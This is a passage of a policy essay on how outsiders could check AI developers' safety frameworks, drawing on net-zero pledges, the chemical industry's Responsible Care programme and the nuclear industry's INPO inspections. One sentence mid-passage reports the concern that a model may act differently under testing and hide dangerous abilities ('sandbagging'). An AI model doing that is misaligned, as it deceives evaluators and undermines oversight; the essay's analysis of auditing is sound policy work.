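Any one model is harder to check because developers replace their models quickly. If a developer releases a major model every four months and an audit takes three, the findings will be current for only a month before the next release. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid.

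On the other hand, fast replacement makes the developer easier to judge. It will have to apply its framework 15 times in five years, while a company with a 2030 climate target will face one deadline. The executives who made the promise will probably still be there for most of those releases. Outsiders could therefore quickly compile a record of how well the developer keeps its promise, as long as they can see the tests.

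### Sudden harm

Emissions do their damage gradually, so a check that comes a year late is still useful, but an AI catastrophe could be sudden. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He points out that if the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass the law. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about aviation and nuclear power, where companies learned gradually from accidents.

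AI safety frameworks are harder for outsiders to check than net-zero pledges, because the checks have to come before the harm and a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Smaller incidents can help, as when investigators learned a lot from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody can be sure that one will come before a catastrophe.

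The risk of sudden harm is also why frameworks use thresholds instead of dates. To see how this changes the job of checking, suppose Harrow Ceramics, the invented tile maker, replaces its 2050 target with this pledge:

> Once global warming reaches 1.5°C, we will stop firing our kilns until we have fitted carbon capture.

Harrow could burn as much gas as it liked for years without breaking its pledge, and no one could tell from its annual emissions figures whether it would keep that pledge. As warming approached 1.5°C, Harrow's lawyers would ask whether one hot year counted or only a twenty-year average, and using the average might give the company another decade. If many companies had made the same pledge, they would all have to stop work at the same time, and governments would face heavy pressure to release them from it.

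A sensible checker would focus less on Harrow's emissions than on whether it had ordered the equipment, tried it on one kiln, and agreed on who would decide that the world had reached 1.5°C. For AI, the checker would ask whether a developer's safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold, and whether somebody other than the developer can decide when it has.

Harrow's pledge is bad because emissions below the threshold still add to global warming. A model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen adds hardly any risk that someone will make one, so a threshold is a reasonable choice for AI. But a threshold leaves no steady progress to measure, and measuring progress towards a target is much of what climate analysts do.

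### Who can put pressure on developers

Outside shareholders have less leverage over private or founder-controlled AI developers than over large polluters, and governments often want their own country's developers to win. Fewer of the people with influence over a developer therefore have a reason to ask for outside checks, which makes outside checking harder.

Governments could make up for much of this because they can order a company to admit inspectors, whereas most shareholders can only ask. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements and require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want to know how carefully the developer tests its models.

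### If only the emitter could measure emissions

The most important difference is that developers control most of the evidence about their models. Companies would have similar control over emissions data if carbon dioxide could be detected only by instruments that each company built and kept on its own premises, and if nobody could estimate emissions from fuel bills. Harrow promised to cut its operating emissions by 5%, from 500,000 tonnes in 2020 to 475,000 in 2030. If it reported exactly 475,000 in 2030 under those conditions, outsiders would have no independent way to check the figure.

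The Net Zero Tracker could still apply its seven criteria, the SBTi could still approve or reject Harrow's target, and raters could still grade its plan. But none of them could tell whether Harrow had cut its emissions. The cheapest way for Harrow to meet its target would be to measure badly, perhaps by putting the instrument in the chimney of its cleanest kiln. A competitor that measured every chimney would look dirtier and might have to make expensive cuts.

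Governments in that world would need to send inspectors with their own instruments, protect employees who reported tampering, and punish careless measurement as severely as excess emissions, because a better checklist would not be enough.

Climate data isn't as good as this contrast suggests. Companies report their own emissions, often without much assurance, and their figures for suppliers can be little more than guesses. AI testing is also partly open, since anybody can test a model after its release, but the public version usually has safeguards that hide what the underlying model can do. Unlike carbon dioxide, a model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues warn that it could conceal dangerous abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging".

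Secrecy makes outside checking much harder. Some secrecy is justified, because the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers.

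The premise about conditions is therefore about half right. Outsiders can judge AI developers' promises at least as easily as climate pledges, and perhaps more easily because there are so few documents, but they are much less able to judge what developers do.

### Other choices of precedent

Some writers on voluntary AI commitments draw lessons from industries where accidents kill people. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use aviation and nuclear power because human safety is paramount in both and industry bodies have been key to improving it. Wildeford describes how airlines' voluntary practices became the basis of formal regulation, much as Hale describes for climate disclosure, but he doubts that there will be decades to do this for AI, as there were for aviation.

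The reasons for choosing aviation or nuclear power as a precedent weaken the climate comparison, though choosing them doesn't mean rejecting it. A safety framework is meant to prevent disasters, and net-zero pledges offer no experience of inspecting companies to prevent them. Net zero has one advantage as a precedent, because companies made their pledges before the worst damage had happened. The chemical and nuclear industries set up their best-known safety programmes only after a disaster, and AI developers are trying to act before one happens.

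### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Canadian companies responded with a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1989. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution.

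The American association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, which no organisation could do for net zero. The programme had more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own goals and assessed their own progress. For example, a company had to reduce its waste, but the code did not specify how much, so using less paper in the office could count. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

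King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

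Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it provides little information about the rest. The study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period.

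Responsible Care did much better on accidents, according to *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). The paper's main estimate is that taking part prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same starting level. The true effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme.

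The difference is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may injure its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a developer would also suffer if it lost control of its own model. It is less encouraging for misuse, where most of the victims would be outsiders. Chemical accidents were also common enough for companies to learn from them and for researchers to count them.

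The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which seems like exactly the reform needed, given King and Lenox's results. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

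One explanation is that the codes mostly covered procedures. A certifier could confirm that a plant had a waste reduction programme even if the plant emitted as much as before. An AI auditor could similarly certify that a developer had a process for choosing "appropriate" safeguards without finding out whether the safeguards worked. These results should lower confidence that validation alone will change what AI developers do.

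Besides compulsory membership, Responsible Care had comparable public data on individual plants, including those of non-members, because American law required it. Researchers could therefore test the programme within about ten years of its launch. The data on net-zero pledges is patchier, and AI has no equivalent.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

After a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect its own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how INPO worked around 2010.

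INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection involved about 20 people, many on loan from other power companies, and took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5, which triggered a shutdown. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed the grades. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting.

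Several outside pressures made the grades matter. INPO reported serious problems to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The industry's joint insurance company charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. Devanney, who writes a pro-nuclear blog, adds that American law in effect made the plants insure each other, so every company could lose money from another's accident.

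In the 1980s INPO's inspectors found many problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The regulator shut the plant down, INPO harshly criticised the owner's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president told the oil spill commission that safety had improved greatly, with the average reactor going from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. INPO may not have caused all of this improvement, since the inquiry into Three Mile Island also called for stricter government standards, and there is no comparison group because every company joined. Still, the evidence for INPO is stronger than the evidence for net-zero validation. INPO also had three things that net zero lacked: inspectors with full access, a regulator that could act on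 their findings, and companies that stood to lose heavily from each other's failures.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in going easy on it. In the nuclear industry, INPO supplied most of the information and the regulator supplied the threat of sanctions. King makes a similar point in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saying that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial checks. This may help explain why certification alone did so little for Responsible Care.

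### An INPO for AI

There are fewer leading AI developers than there were nuclear power companies, so an AI version of INPO would be a practical size. Inspecting twelve developers twice a year would take 24 inspections, compared with INPO's 33. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, which split among twelve developers would be about $8 million each. That is less than 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, although AI specialists would probably cost more to hire.

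The main obstacle is competition. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear power companies, which made it easier for them to lend each other inspectors. OpenAI is unlikely to let Google DeepMind's engineers study its unreleased models for two weeks. The oil spill commission saw similar problems for oil companies, which use varied technology, guard trade secrets and worry about antitrust claims. An AI body would therefore need mostly permanent staff, paid well enough to turn down jobs at the companies they inspect.

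INPO also keeps its grades confidential. This may make companies more open with inspectors, but the public has to trust a body that the industry pays for. A similar body for AI could give its full reports to the government and publish a summary.

Even INPO has trouble recruiting new kinds of companies. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit fully. An AI body could easily sign up today's leading developers but miss a start-up that later catches up with them.

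A voluntary body can weaken the regulator that makes it effective. Camacho also reports that the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The Federation of American Scientists worried similarly that policymakers might rely too much on AI frameworks because developers seem to be taking safety seriously.

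### Whether AI should copy the climate tools

The case for copying the climate tools is that they are cheap and already partly exist for AI. Vague frameworks are a problem, and checklists and ratings are a good way to expose them. Policymakers can consider the tools worth a few million dollars without proof that they cut emissions.

But the tools could also make developers look safer than they are. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. The programme could thus give members' reputations some protection even though it hadn't made them cut pollution any faster. An AI developer with a validated framework and a good grade might get the same protection while testing its models carelessly.

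The net-zero precedent supports copying the climate tools that make promises clearer, because inspectors need a clear framework to inspect against. It gives policymakers little help in finding out whether AI developers keep those promises, which is a good reason not to use the climate tools alone. The nuclear industry is a better starting point for checking compliance.
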